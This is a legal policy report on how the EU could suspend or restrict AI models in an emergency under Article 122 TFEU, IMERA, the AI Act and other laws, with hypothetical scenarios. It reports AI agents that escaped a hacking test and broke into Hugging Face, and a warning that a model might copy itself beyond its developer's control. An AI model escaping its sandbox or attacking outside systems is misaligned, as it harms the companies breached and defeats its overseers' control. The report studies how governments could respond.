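It is less certain whether the DSA covers a separate chatbot. The DSA's definitions assume a service that passes on, stores or finds information from other people, and a chatbot mostly writes its own. One that also searches the web looks more like a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025. That is far above the threshold for designation, but the Commission must still designate the service, and in early 2026 it was still examining the question. Even a designation would not cover the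 API through which other companies use OpenAI's models, or model weights that people run on their own machines.

AI inside a large platform now comes under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. According to the Omnibus's recitals, the Commission may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This protects companies from speculative searches for violations, but in a crisis it could force the Commission to request the same information twice.

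The DSA's harshest measure, under Article 51, is a court-ordered block on access to a service. The national authority can ask a court for a four-week block if the service keeps breaking the rules, causes serious harm and commits a criminal offence that threatens people's lives or safety. The court can allow extensions. The Commission can ask the authority to start this procedure against a very large platform. The procedure is a last resort, and because it depends on a judge in one member state, it is poorly suited to an emergency affecting the whole Union.

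### Product safety, crisis coordination and the solidarity clause

Article 28 of the General Product Safety Regulation, (EU) 2023/988, allows the Commission to prohibit, suspend or restrict the sale of a product throughout the EU if the product seriously endangers consumers' health or safety and three conditions hold. The conditions are that member states differ significantly on how to deal with the risk, that no more specific EU procedure can deal with it quickly enough, and that only action at EU level can be effective. In urgent cases the measure can take effect at once, and the Commission has 14 days to put it to a committee of national representatives. The Commission used an earlier version of this power against cigarette lighters that small children could operate and against furniture and shoes treated with a toxic mould inhibitor.

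Such a measure would bind private firms. The AI Act's recitals describe the General Product Safety Regulation as a safety net for AI systems that are not high-risk. The Commission could use the power against a talking toy whose AI encouraged children to hurt themselves. But the regulation defines a product as an "item", and it is doubtful whether a model that people use over the internet is one. The power also covers only risks to consumers' health and safety, so the Commission could not use it against a model that criminals were using to rob banks.

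The Council's Integrated Political Crisis Response arrangements (IPCR) are a procedure for quickly bringing together ministers, ambassadors, the Commission and outside experts and giving them the same information. The member state that holds the Council's rotating presidency can activate them, and governments used them during the pandemic and after the invasion of Ukraine. In an AI emergency, governments would probably first discuss whether to restrict a model through the IPCR, but they would need one of the other laws to do it because the IPCR cannot bind firms.

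Article 222 TFEU, the solidarity clause, applies when a member state suffers a terrorist attack or a natural or man-made disaster. A large AI-enabled cyber attack could qualify. The EU must then mobilise "all the instruments at its disposal" to help, including military resources that member states make available. Under the Council's 2014 rules for applying the clause, the affected state must ask for help, and may do so only if the crisis clearly overwhelms its capacities. After the 2015 Paris attacks, France invoked the EU's separate mutual defence clause instead. Article 222 creates duties for the EU and its member states but not for companies. A government could use it to request engineers to repair a hospital's computers, but would need another legal basis to order an AI company to switch off the model that had damaged them.

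## What member states must accept and what they keep

A government may have to apply an AI restriction it opposes. Other governments can outvote it in the Council under Article 122(1), and the Commission can act against a model provider under the AI Act without its consent. The treaties reserve some security matters to the states, but the Court of Justice reads most of these reservations narrowly.

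### What an outvoted government must do

Suppose the Council suspended a widely used AI model by a regulation under Article 122(1), and Portugal voted against it. Under Article 288 TFEU, a regulation binds in full and applies directly in every member state. The Portuguese parliament would not have to pass a law first, so it could not delay the order by doing nothing. The provider would have to stop serving customers in Portugal on the same day as in the rest of the EU.

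If a Portuguese law guaranteed schools access to the model, Portuguese judges and officials would have to ignore that law while the suspension lasted. The Court established this primacy of EU law in *Costa v ENEL* (1964). It added in *Simmenthal* (1978) that a national judge must not wait for parliament or a constitutional court to remove the conflicting law.

Portugal would also have to help enforce the suspension, because the EU has few inspectors of its own. It would have to name an authority, give it the necessary powers, and set penalties if the regulation left them to member states. A reluctant government might inspect rarely and impose small fines. But since a 1989 case about fraud involving imported maize in Greece, the Court has required states to pursue breaches of EU law as diligently as similar breaches of national law.

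Some national constitutional courts do not accept that EU law always overrides national law. In 2020 the German Federal Constitutional Court held that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers when it upheld the European Central Bank's bond purchases. A constitutional court that did not regard an AI ban as economic policy could likewise tell its country's authorities not to enforce the ban. Such cases usually take years, so the risk is greater for an open-ended ban than for a short suspension.

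### The relocation ruling of 2017

An asylum dispute provides the best evidence of how the Court treats outvoted governments. Article 78(3) TFEU allows the Council to adopt provisional measures when a sudden inflow of people from outside the EU causes an emergency. In September 2015 the Council used it to relocate 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states over two years. The Council adopted the decision 13 days after the Commission proposed it, three days faster than the quickest of the 2022 energy regulations, even though the Council had to consult Parliament. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Joined Cases C-643/15 and C-647/15* (2017) records that the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against and Finland abstained. Slovakia and Hungary sued, and the Court rejected all their arguments.

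*‘Emergency Powers’ of the European Union* treats Articles 78(3) and 122 as parts of one system, so the judgment is a reasonable guide to Article 122(1). The analogy is imperfect because Article 78(3) expressly requires an emergency and provisional measures, while Article 122(1) does not.

The two governments pointed out that EU leaders had agreed in June 2015 to distribute refugees "by consensus". The Court of Justice of the European Union (2017) replied that this agreement concerned an earlier plan for 40,000 people, and that the leaders could not change a voting rule in the treaties anyway. A government worried about AI restrictions should therefore not rely on a political promise that the Council will only act unanimously.

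Slovakia and Hungary also objected that the decision departed from asylum laws that Parliament had helped to pass. The Court allowed this because the exceptions were temporary, covered a limited group of people and did not permanently replace those laws. If the same reasoning applies to Article 122(1), the Council could suspend a model that complied with the AI Act, but it could not use repeated suspensions to rewrite the Act.

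The Court refused to limit an emergency measure to the time the EU would need to pass an ordinary law, because nobody can know that time in advance. The Commission had proposed a permanent relocation law on the same day as the emergency decision, and two years later that law had still not passed. If the Commission proposed an AI suspension together with an amending law, the amending law could be delayed in the same way, so the suspension would need its own end date.

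Slovakia argued that the inflow was not "sudden" because arrivals had been rising for years. The Court accepted the Council's view because the numbers had jumped. The EU's border agency counted 137,000 irregular crossings into Greece in July and August 2015, 250% more than in May and June. If attacks had risen as sharply, the Court would probably also reject a state's argument that an AI restriction was unjustified because experts had long predicted the danger. But the Court stressed that the emergency had begun before the Council acted, so the judgment gives little support to a restriction based only on test results.

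Governments that asked for an exception did better than those that sued. The Council suspended 30% of Austria's quota and all of Sweden's for a year, and the Court cited these adjustments as evidence that the scheme was proportionate. An AI regulation could also let states request exceptions. A state whose ambulance service depended on the suspended model might, for example, get three more months to replace it.

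### What happens when a state refuses

Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic largely ignored the scheme. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Joined Cases C-715/17, C-718/17 and C-719/17* (2020), Poland offered 100 places and filled none, Hungary offered none, and the Czech Republic offered 50 and took in 12 people. The Commission sued all three and won. The Court held that a state must apply an EU act from its adoption, even while a challenge is pending. A government that wants to wait must ask the Court to suspend the act, which neither Slovakia nor Hungary had done.

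The three governments nevertheless got most of what they wanted. The scheme expired in September 2017, and the April 2020 judgment only declared that they had broken the law. A six-month AI suspension would also end long before such a judgment. The Court can act faster if asked for interim measures. In 2021 it ordered Poland to pay €500,000 a day for ignoring an interim order to stop mining lignite at Turów.

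Defiance would also achieve less against an AI restriction than it did against relocation. Relocation depended on each government offering places, so a government could stop it by doing nothing. An order to suspend a model would go to the provider, which could cut off Portuguese users without Portugal's help. Portugal's refusal would mainly affect what happened on its own territory, for instance if a data centre there kept running a copy of published weights. The Court noted in 2020 that a ruling against a state can support claims for compensation. If attackers used the copy in that data centre to rob a French bank, the bank might therefore sue Portugal, though it would have to prove that enforcement would have prevented the loss.

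### The security reservations

Several provisions reserve security matters to the member states:

| Provision | What it reserves | Use against an AI restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union | National security, as each state's sole responsibility | Possible, if the state shows that obeying would keep it from protecting its security |
| Article 72 TFEU | Law and order and internal security | None against an order under Article 122(1) or 114, because it limits only EU law on borders, asylum, justice and policing |
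| Article 346 TFEU | Security secrets, and measures on the production of and trade in arms | Possible for AI made specifically for military purposes, but not for a general assistant |
| Article 347 TFEU | Measures in war, under a threat of war or during serious internal disturbances | Only in extreme cases, and the state must consult the others |
| Article 2 of the IMERA | National security, law and order, and defence-related products | None outside the IMERA |
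| Article 2(3) of the AI Act | National security, and AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | None outside the AI Act |

Poland and Hungary relied on Article 72 in the relocation case, arguing that dangerous people might be among the refugees. Poland thought a state only had to show that a risk was plausible, but the Court disagreed. It held that the treaties contain no general exception for public security, that it must interpret the specific exceptions strictly, and that a state must prove it needs to use them. The relocation scheme already let governments reject individuals they had reasonable grounds to consider dangerous, but they could not use a general fear of terrorism to reject everyone.

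The two governments also cited Article 4(2), and the Court rejected that argument too. It saw nothing to suggest that they could protect national security only by ignoring the scheme. A government would likewise find it hard to resist an AI regulation with a narrow security exception, because the Court would expect the government to use the exception before it disobeyed the rest.

### A state's own military and intelligence use

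The AI Act does not apply when an army runs an AI system on its own servers only for military purposes. If the Commission withdrew the underlying model from the market, the army could keep using its copy.

An army that rents access to a commercial model could still lose that access. The exemption covers the army's own use but not the provider's sales to other customers, and the provider might respond to a withdrawal order by shutting down its European service. The order would not forbid a separate military service, but the company might not want to run one. A defence ministry that depends on a commercial model therefore needs a contract that guarantees continued access, or its own copy of the weights.

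The exemption also does not cover police who use a system to investigate ordinary crime, or a system that a company sells for both military and civilian purposes. The AI Act still applies in both cases.

The AI Act's national security exemption would not automatically apply to a regulation under Article 122(1). The Council would probably include a similar one, as the EU did in the IMERA, because ministers are unlikely to vote to restrict their own intelligence services. If the Council left it out, a state would have to rely on Article 4(2) TEU.

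The Court would probably accept that argument for real operations, but not for everything a defence ministry does. In a 2021 case about a Slovenian soldier's guard duty, it held that EU rules on working time can apply to the armed forces, but not during military operations or operational training. By analogy, an intelligence service could keep using a banned model to track foreign spies, but a defence ministry's personnel department might have to stop using it to write job advertisements.

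### Orders to private companies

A government might also try to use national security to shield a private company from an EU ban. For example, it could order a provider to keep its model running for the public and say that the country's cyber defences depended on it. *Privacy International* (C-623/17) makes this difficult. The case concerned a British law that let ministers direct telecommunications companies to give the intelligence agencies bulk data about their customers' communications.

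In October 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a national security purpose alone does not take a measure outside EU law. It rejected several states' argument that EU privacy law could not apply because national security is their sole responsibility. The British law in the case required private companies to process data, and EU law regulates how they do so. EU privacy law does not apply if an intelligence agency intercepts the data itself, without imposing duties on the companies.

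On this reasoning, an order to a commercial AI provider is subject to EU law even if a government issues it for security reasons. To override the EU ban, the government would have to show that one of the treaty's exceptions applied and that it needed to go that far.

The analogy has two limits. First, the Court was interpreting a privacy directive with a narrower exemption than the AI Act's, which applies to military and national security uses "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". The Act therefore does not cover a private contractor that runs a targeting system exclusively for the army. Second, a state will not always lose. In *La Quadrature du Net*, decided on the same day, the Court let states order companies to keep everyone's communications data for a limited time if national security faced a genuine and serious threat that was present or foreseeable.

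The Court also distinguished national security from the fight against crime, even serious crime. A threat to national security has to endanger the basic structures of the state or society, as terrorism can. An attack that disabled a country's power grid would probably qualify, but a wave of AI-assisted fraud would not.

### Subsidiarity, proportionality and national parliaments

An outvoted government can ask the Court to annul an AI restriction by arguing that member states could have dealt with the problem themselves (subsidiarity) or that the restriction goes further than necessary (proportionality). It has two months to sue and, unlike a company, does not have to show that the measure affects it directly. Its chances would be poor in an emergency. In the relocation case, the Court asked only whether the scheme was manifestly inappropriate, and it judged the Council's forecasts by the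 information available at the time. It attributed the scheme's limited results partly to states that had not cooperated.

A protocol to the EU treaties gives national parliaments their own right to bring a subsidiarity case. The French National Assembly was the first to use it, when it challenged a 2024 regulation on asylum and migration (C-553/24). The French constitution makes this fairly easy, since 60 of the Assembly's 577 deputies can require such a case, which the government must then pass on to the Court.

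In an opinion that does not bind the judges, Advocate General Ćapeta proposed dismissing the case, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026). In her view, a parliament can use this procedure only to complain about subsidiarity, so the deputies' claims that the EU lacked the power to adopt the regulation, or that the regulation would cost too much, were inadmissible. She did examine the claim that member states could manage the arrivals better themselves, but found the EU's reasons for acting convincing.

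The opinion would still help a parliament that opposed an AI law, because Ćapeta wants the EU institutions to give specific reasons for each law rather than just say that common rules are desirable. If Parliament and the Council used Article 114 to create a power to suspend AI models, they would have to explain why national bans would not work. They could do this quite easily, because AI-enabled attacks cross borders.

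However, the protocol covers only legislative acts, and measures under Article 122 are formally non-legislative. National parliaments therefore could not use this procedure against the kind of measure most likely to bypass them. A parliament would have to persuade its government to sue, which would be difficult if the government had voted for the restriction.

### Can one state ban an AI service alone?

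If the Council does nothing, a member state such as Portugal could still ban an AI assistant within its own ministries at once, since a government can choose its own software. The Czech government did this in 2025, when it barred the public administration from using products of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

A ban for everyone else would conflict with the AI Act, which lets states restrict AI systems only where it authorises them to. Portugal could not ban an assistant just because it considered the Act's standards too low. Article 114 allows a state to introduce stricter rules than a harmonising law, but only if the rules are based on new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment and address a problem specific to that state, so AI-assisted bank fraud would not qualify.

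A national authority can impose a provisional ban under Article 79 of the AI Act only if there is an infringement. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that follow the rules but are still dangerous. The authority can require the company to remove the danger, and the Commission then decides whether the measure was justified. This would be Portugal's best option under the Act for such a system, but it may not be available yet. According to EUR-Lex, the Digital Omnibus postponed both the requirements for high-risk systems and the section on how to classify them. Until that section applies, a company could argue that Article 82 does not cover any system.

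Portugal's authorities also cannot withdraw assistants such as ChatGPT under the Act, because only the AI Office supervises them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for this exclusive supervision. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the exceptions, including AI used by courts, police, border authorities and financial institutions. National authorities still supervise other companies that use these assistants, so Portugal could act against a Portuguese employer that used ChatGPT unlawfully to screen job applicants.

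Other EU laws give a single state more room to act alone. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The authority took similar action against DeepSeek in January 2025. This is the closest any member state has come to banning a major AI service, and the process took days. But the authority had to base its order on privacy violations. Repeating the order against OpenAI would also be harder now, because the company has its European base in Ireland and the Irish authority normally leads in such cases. Other authorities can act alone only in urgent cases, for up to three months.

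The EU's e-commerce directive also protects online services based in another member state. Portugal could restrict a particular service from Ireland to protect public security, public health or consumers. It would normally have to ask Ireland to act first and notify the Commission, though it could skip these steps in an emergency. It could not use this exception to ban a whole category of services, as the Court held in 2023 in a case about an Austrian law on online platforms.

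Where no EU law settles the matter, the treaty's rules on free movement still apply. A state may restrict a service from another member state if it faces a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to public policy, public security or public health, and if a milder measure would not be enough. In *Omega* (2004), the Court let the German city of Bonn ban a laser game in which players pretended to kill each other, although the equipment came from Britain, where the game was legal. Portugal could act without the agreement of other states, but it would need evidence. It could more easily restrict an American or Chinese provider with no European subsidiary, which cannot rely on the freedom to provide services within the EU.

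Portugal would have the most freedom over training, which the AI Act mostly does not regulate. It could probably pause a training run in a Portuguese data centre if it had good evidence that the run was dangerous. A company could object that recital 1 bars states from restricting "development", but the Act can hardly reserve to the EU something that its articles exclude. The developer could still move the run to Spain, and once the model was on the European market, Portugal could again keep it out only if the Act allowed it.

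## Three AI emergencies tested against the instruments

A single member state can act against a service or a data centre on its own territory, but the emergencies in which governments might turn to Article 122 would probably affect many states at once. The three below are hypothetical:

- **Payment attacks.** A US company sells access to a model over the internet and has published the weights of an earlier version. Criminals use both to break into payment companies and hauliers. Card payments have failed in four member states for three days, and lorries carrying food and medicines are stuck in their depots.
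- **Escape warning.** Independent evaluators report that a new model may be able to copy itself to outside servers and escape its developer's control. It has not done so, and nobody has suffered any damage.
- **Training halt.** Several governments conclude that AI is advancing too fast and ask the EU to stop all training runs above 10^26 computing operations indefinitely.

The table gives the likely answers to the four questions about each instrument. In the table, the AI Act represents the EU's ordinary powers because, of those powers, it comes closest to allowing an AI restriction.

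| Emergency | Instrument | Is the trigger met? | Who decides? | What could companies have to do? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment attacks | Article 122(1) | Probably | Council | Block a function, suspend the model, stop hosting it | Months, renewable |
| Payment attacks | IMERA | Possibly, because of the deliveries | Council, then Commission | Answer questions or explain why not; keep promises to prioritise orders | Six months, renewable |
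| Payment attacks | AI Act | Yes | Commission | Provider restricts or withdraws the model | No fixed limit |
| Escape warning | Article 122(1) | Probably not, unless the economy has already reacted | Council | Probably nothing that would survive in court | Not applicable |
| Escape warning | IMERA | Possibly, for the vigilance mode | Council | Nothing binding | Six months, renewable |
| Escape warning | AI Act | Yes if the model is on the market; disputed if not | Commission | Provider reduces the risk or withdraws the model | No fixed limit |
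| Training halt | Article 122(1) | No | Council | Nothing | An indefinite halt would not be temporary |
| Training halt | IMERA | No | Council | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Training halt | AI Act | No | Commission | Assess and reduce risks, but not stop training | Not applicable |

### Has anyone proposed this?

No official, scholar or campaigner appears to have publicly proposed using Article 122 or the IMERA to restrict AI, so the answers in the table are this report's own analysis.

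The Commission says publicly that it does not need new powers. In October 2026, Commissioner Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). A month earlier, a Commission spokesperson claimed that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Commission President von der Leyen has invited the leading AI companies to discuss how the EU can support their efforts to "pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026), which suggests that she prefers voluntary restraint.

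In the closest academic proposal, *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that governments should have emergency authority to interrupt AI "at the infrastructure layer", which would presumably include the cloud companies that run it. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop or when the system could restart.

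Some members of the European Parliament consider EU rules inadequate for models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software (Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*). But at least one of them, the Czech Green Markéta Gregorová, urged the EU to obtain Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible" (Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*). A proposal to suspend such a model would meet opposition from people who want to use it for defence.

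### The break-in at Hugging Face

A real incident gives some idea of how high the triggers are. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. The research institute METR found that about 700 agents attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

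The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its platform, and it verified that its published software was clean.

The incident would not have met any of the emergency triggers. Under Article 122(1), the Council could not have described one company's security breach as a problem in the economic situation. IMERA's emergency mode requires a disruption of free movement or supply chains, and there was none. Vigilance mode would have been a little easier to argue for, because many companies build products on files from Hugging Face. If the agents had hidden malicious code in those files, the Commission could have argued within hours that a crisis was likely. It could have turned to Article 122(1) once the companies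 that installed the code began to fail.

The AI Act would have helped the EU find out about the incident but not stop it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the break-in but may not cover future incidents. OpenAI did inform the AI Office, but it filed no formal report about another incident, in which its models got out of a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. In any case, the Commission could not yet enforce the Act against model providers in July.

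American legislators have proposed more precise triggers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress that month, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to slow down or shut down their most powerful models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* lists the events that developers would have to report, including 10 or more deaths, $100 million in damage and a loss of control. But the reporting duty would not cover "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began in a test. EU drafters could borrow the numbers but should leave out the testing exception.

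The incident also shows that the EU may not know which company should receive an emergency order. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible, and OpenAI publicly identified its own agents only on 21 July. For those five days, the EU could not have told the right company to stop. An emergency law should therefore require every provider of a capable model to search its records and report whether its model might be involved.

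### The payment attacks

Article 122(1) suits the payment attacks better than the other two emergencies because the economic harm has already happened. The treaty's example concerns difficulties in the supply of "products", which would cover shortages of food and medicines. Payments are a service, so the Council would have to rely on the article's general wording to cover them. A careful drafter would therefore begin with the food and medicine shortages.

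The IMERA would help restart deliveries, for instance through joint purchases of security services, but it does not cover payments and provides no power to suspend the model.

The AI Act would be the quickest tool. On the first day, the Commission could send the provider an Article 93 request to restrict the model, together with an interim measure. The Council would then have to explain why Article 122(1) was also needed. It could rightly point out that the AI Act gives the Commission no power over cloud companies or businesses that run the published weights. An Article 122(1) regulation would be most likely to survive in court if it filled only this gap and left the rest to the AI Act.

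The Council could probably act faster than it did in 2022, when its quickest energy regulation took 16 days. On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, von der Leyen announced a ban on the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik. The Council adopted it two days later, on 1 March, even though the ban was a sanction and needed every government's agreement.

### A regulation with the best chance

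A Council regulation to restore payments and deliveries might contain the following provisions:

1. **Economic harm.** The recitals state how many payments have failed in each member state, which goods are missing and what this has cost. They also present the evidence that the attackers are using the model.
2. **The provider.** It must block the functions used in the attacks, such as breaking into other people's networks, and close the attackers' accounts. It must suspend the whole model only if the Commission's tests show that the block does not work.
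3. **Other companies.** Repositories must remove the published weights. Cloud companies must stop running them for customers who cannot show a legitimate use. Businesses that run their own copies must disconnect them from the internet.
4. **Exemptions.** Hospitals, emergency services and approved security teams keep full access. The regulation does not apply to military or intelligence use. A state can ask for 30 extra days for an essential public service.
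5. **Solidarity.** States that are less affected lend technical staff to the others and help them to transport goods.
6. **Duration.** The measures last 60 days. The Council can extend them twice, by 60 days each time, on a Commission proposal.
7. **Review.** The Commission publishes a report every two weeks. The provider can ask it to lift the order at any time and must receive a reasoned answer within five working days.
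8. **Penalties.** The Commission can fine the provider up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of disobedience. Member states set the penalties for other companies.

The Commission should avoid overstating the harm. If €2 billion in card payments failed every day, the damage after three days would be well below €6 billion, because many customers would pay in cash or buy later. The provider could easily challenge an inflated figure in court.

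A recent case shows why the order should block functions instead of excluding groups of people. Perez recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored worldwide access on 1 July, after training a filter to block the method of bypassing its safeguards that had worried the government. The interruption lasted 19 days, so 60 days is a reasonable first limit for an order that a provider can end by fixing a specific fault.

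The exemption for security teams follows from what happened at Hugging Face. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on their own computers. An order that blocked attack code for everyone, or that made companies delete all their downloaded models, could leave defenders worse off than the attackers.

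The fines are modest, at most about €82 million for a provider with an annual turnover of €10 billion that ignored the order for the full 60 days. The Council could set a higher rate, but the provider would probably care more about the threat to cut off the model's European hosting. The treaties pose no obvious obstacle to EU-level fines, since Article 261 TFEU expressly mentions penalties in Council regulations and allows the Court of Justice to review them in full.

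### How a court would test the order

If the court accepted the legal basis, it would turn to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has no clause allowing it to be suspended in an emergency. Under Article 52(1), a limit on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, serve a recognised general interest and be proportionate.

The ban on RT is the best guide to how EU judges might rule. RT's French subsidiary challenged the ban, and the General Court upheld it on 27 July 2022, less than five months after the company sued. The judgment shows that EU judges will accept a Union-wide ban on a named company's service if the ban is temporary and the Council has evidence for it. It is not a precedent for Article 122(1), however, because the ban was based on the EU's foreign policy powers.

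Proportionality would probably be the main dispute. The provider could argue, as Anthropic did against the American order, that other public models have comparable capabilities. If the attackers could switch models in an afternoon, the order would achieve very little. The Council's best reply is that even a short interruption gives banks time to repair the weaknesses the attackers are exploiting. That is plausible, especially if the attackers have built their tools around one model. But by the same reasoning, the order would become harder to justify once the banks had finished their repairs, even before the 60 days were over.

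The provider could also rely on the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16 of the Charter. The Court gives public authorities considerable room to limit this freedom. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), for example, it allowed the EU to make a broadcaster give competitors short extracts from football matches for no more than the cost of providing access. Blocking one function for 60 days would probably be lawful, but suspending the whole model for six months would be far more doubtful if the provider had no other product.

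The right to property in Article 17 would help the provider less, because the Court does not treat expected income or market share as property and the provider would keep its weights. Businesses that had adapted the published weights with their own data would have a better claim, since an order to delete their adapted copies would destroy work they could not easily recover. The draft therefore requires businesses to disconnect their copies but not delete them.

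The right to an effective remedy in Article 47 mainly concerns reasons and evidence. In the RT case, the General Court accepted that exceptional urgency justified imposing the ban without first hearing the company. It would probably rule the same way on an AI provider. But the Council would have to explain its decision afterwards. In *Kadi* (2008), the Court of Justice annulled an asset freeze as it applied to a Saudi businessman, partly because the Council had never told him the evidence against him. The American order to Anthropic would probably have failed this test, since the government disclosed no specific national security finding. EU judges can examine some secret material without showing all of it to the company, so the Council could protect details that would help attackers.

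### Suspending the order while the case is pending

Under Articles 278 and 279 TFEU, a provider that has sued can ask the court's president to suspend the order until the judgment. It must show three things:

- It has a serious argument that the order is unlawful.
- It would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment.
- Its interest in a suspension outweighs the public interest in keeping the order.

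The provider would meet the first condition easily because nobody has used Article 122(1) in this way before. The second would be harder, since the courts normally regard financial loss as reparable unless it threatens the company's survival or permanently changes its market position. If the provider had a worldwide turnover of €10 billion and earned €300 million a year from the model in the EU, losing all of that income for 60 days would cost it about €49 million, or 0.5% of its turnover. A small European company with a single model would have a much better chance because it might go bankrupt in that time. A large provider could argue that its customers would move to competitors and never come back, but it would need evidence.

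Even a company that can show irreparable harm may lose on the third condition. In 2023 the president of the General Court temporarily suspended Amazon's duty under the Digital Services Act to publish information about its advertisements. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed this in March 2024. He accepted that Amazon might suffer serious and irreparable harm but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the law. If shops and pharmacies were running out of goods, the public interest would weigh even more heavily against an AI provider. In 2022 the president of the General Court refused a suspension to RT's French subsidiary within about three weeks of its request.

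The provider's chances of a suspension would improve with time. By the second extension, payments might be working again while the provider's losses kept growing. A president who had refused to suspend the original order might well suspend the extension.

Companies bound by national enforcement measures, such as a cloud company in Ireland, could also go to a national court. Since *Zuckerfabrik* (1991), national judges have been able to suspend measures that apply an EU regulation, but only if they seriously doubt that the regulation is valid and refer the question to the Court of Justice. The other conditions are similar.

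### Providers abroad and downloaded weights

An order that stopped sales only in the EU might not stop the attacks, because a criminal outside the EU could keep using the model against European banks. The provider would have to block the dangerous functions for its customers everywhere.

EU law leaves some room for measures that reach beyond the EU. In *Intel* (2017), the Court of Justice confirmed that EU competition law can apply to conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. In a 2019 case about insults on Facebook, it held that the EU's e-commerce directive did not prevent a national court from ordering a company to remove content worldwide, within the limits of international law. Neither case concerned an emergency regulation, but attacks that stop payments in four member states would easily meet the *Intel* test.

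Making a foreign provider obey is a separate problem. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) notes that the AI Act applies to systems sold or used in the EU wherever the provider is, and an Article 122(1) regulation could do the same. If the company has offices, bank accounts or large customers in Europe, the Commission can put real pressure on it. If it has none, it may never pay a fine, and the EU would have to rely on European cloud companies, app stores and internet providers to cut off the service. Cooperation from the provider's own government would be far more effective. According to Perez, Axios reported that Anthropic had only 90 minutes to comply with the American order in June.

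Criminals who have already downloaded the weights would ignore an order to delete them. The EU could still make the weights harder to use on a large scale, because running a capable model for many attacks at once takes a lot of computing power, which criminals often rent. This is why the draft regulation includes cloud companies. But these companies cannot always tell which model a customer is running, and inspecting customers' data would raise privacy problems. Requiring them to act on specific warnings from banks, security agencies or the AI Office would be more practical.

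Member states may be able to do some of this already. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, lets national authorities give large cloud companies binding instructions on preventing or remedying security incidents. It is less clear whether they could use this power when a cloud company's systems are working normally and a customer is using them to attack someone else. The Council could settle the question in the emergency regulation.

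Removing the published version of the model from repositories and large clouds would slow down less skilled attackers and make it more expensive to run many attacks at once, but it would do little against a well-equipped group. The Commission should admit this limit in the recitals, because a court is more likely to accept a measure meant to reduce the attacks somewhat than one meant to end them.

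### The escape warning

Neither emergency instrument would do much here. A test result alone probably does not amount to an "economic situation" under Article 122, and the IMERA's vigilance mode would only let authorities monitor supply chains and prepare.

The AI Act was written with this kind of risk in mind. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) quotes recital 110, under which systemic risks include "reasonably foreseeable" effects such as the disruption of critical sectors. If the model is on the European market, the Commission can test it and request that the provider reduce the risk. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that such measures might include restricting a model's access to the internet until the provider solves the safety problem. That would be a sensible first step against an escape and much milder than withdrawing the model.

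If the developer has not released the model, the Commission would face the same dispute about its powers as in the OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On that view, it could intervene before an escape, when intervention is most useful. But it may not have the power to restrict a model at every stage the duty covers.

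A well-documented warning would help the Commission show that its request was proportionate. In *Pfizer* (2002), the General Court upheld the Council's withdrawal of an antibiotic used in animal feed, although scientists had not proved that it endangered people. But the Court required a scientific assessment and did not accept purely hypothetical risks. Evaluators who could show that the model had copied itself in a realistic test would meet this standard more easily than evaluators who only thought that it might. *Pfizer* concerned a law that already allowed the Council to withdraw feed additives, however, so it does not help the Commission argue that a safety risk is an "economic situation".

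The US order to Anthropic in June was also based on a warning rather than actual damage, and the government called it an export control. The EU's own export controls restrict what leaves the EU, so they would not keep out an American model or stop a European developer from running its model within the EU.

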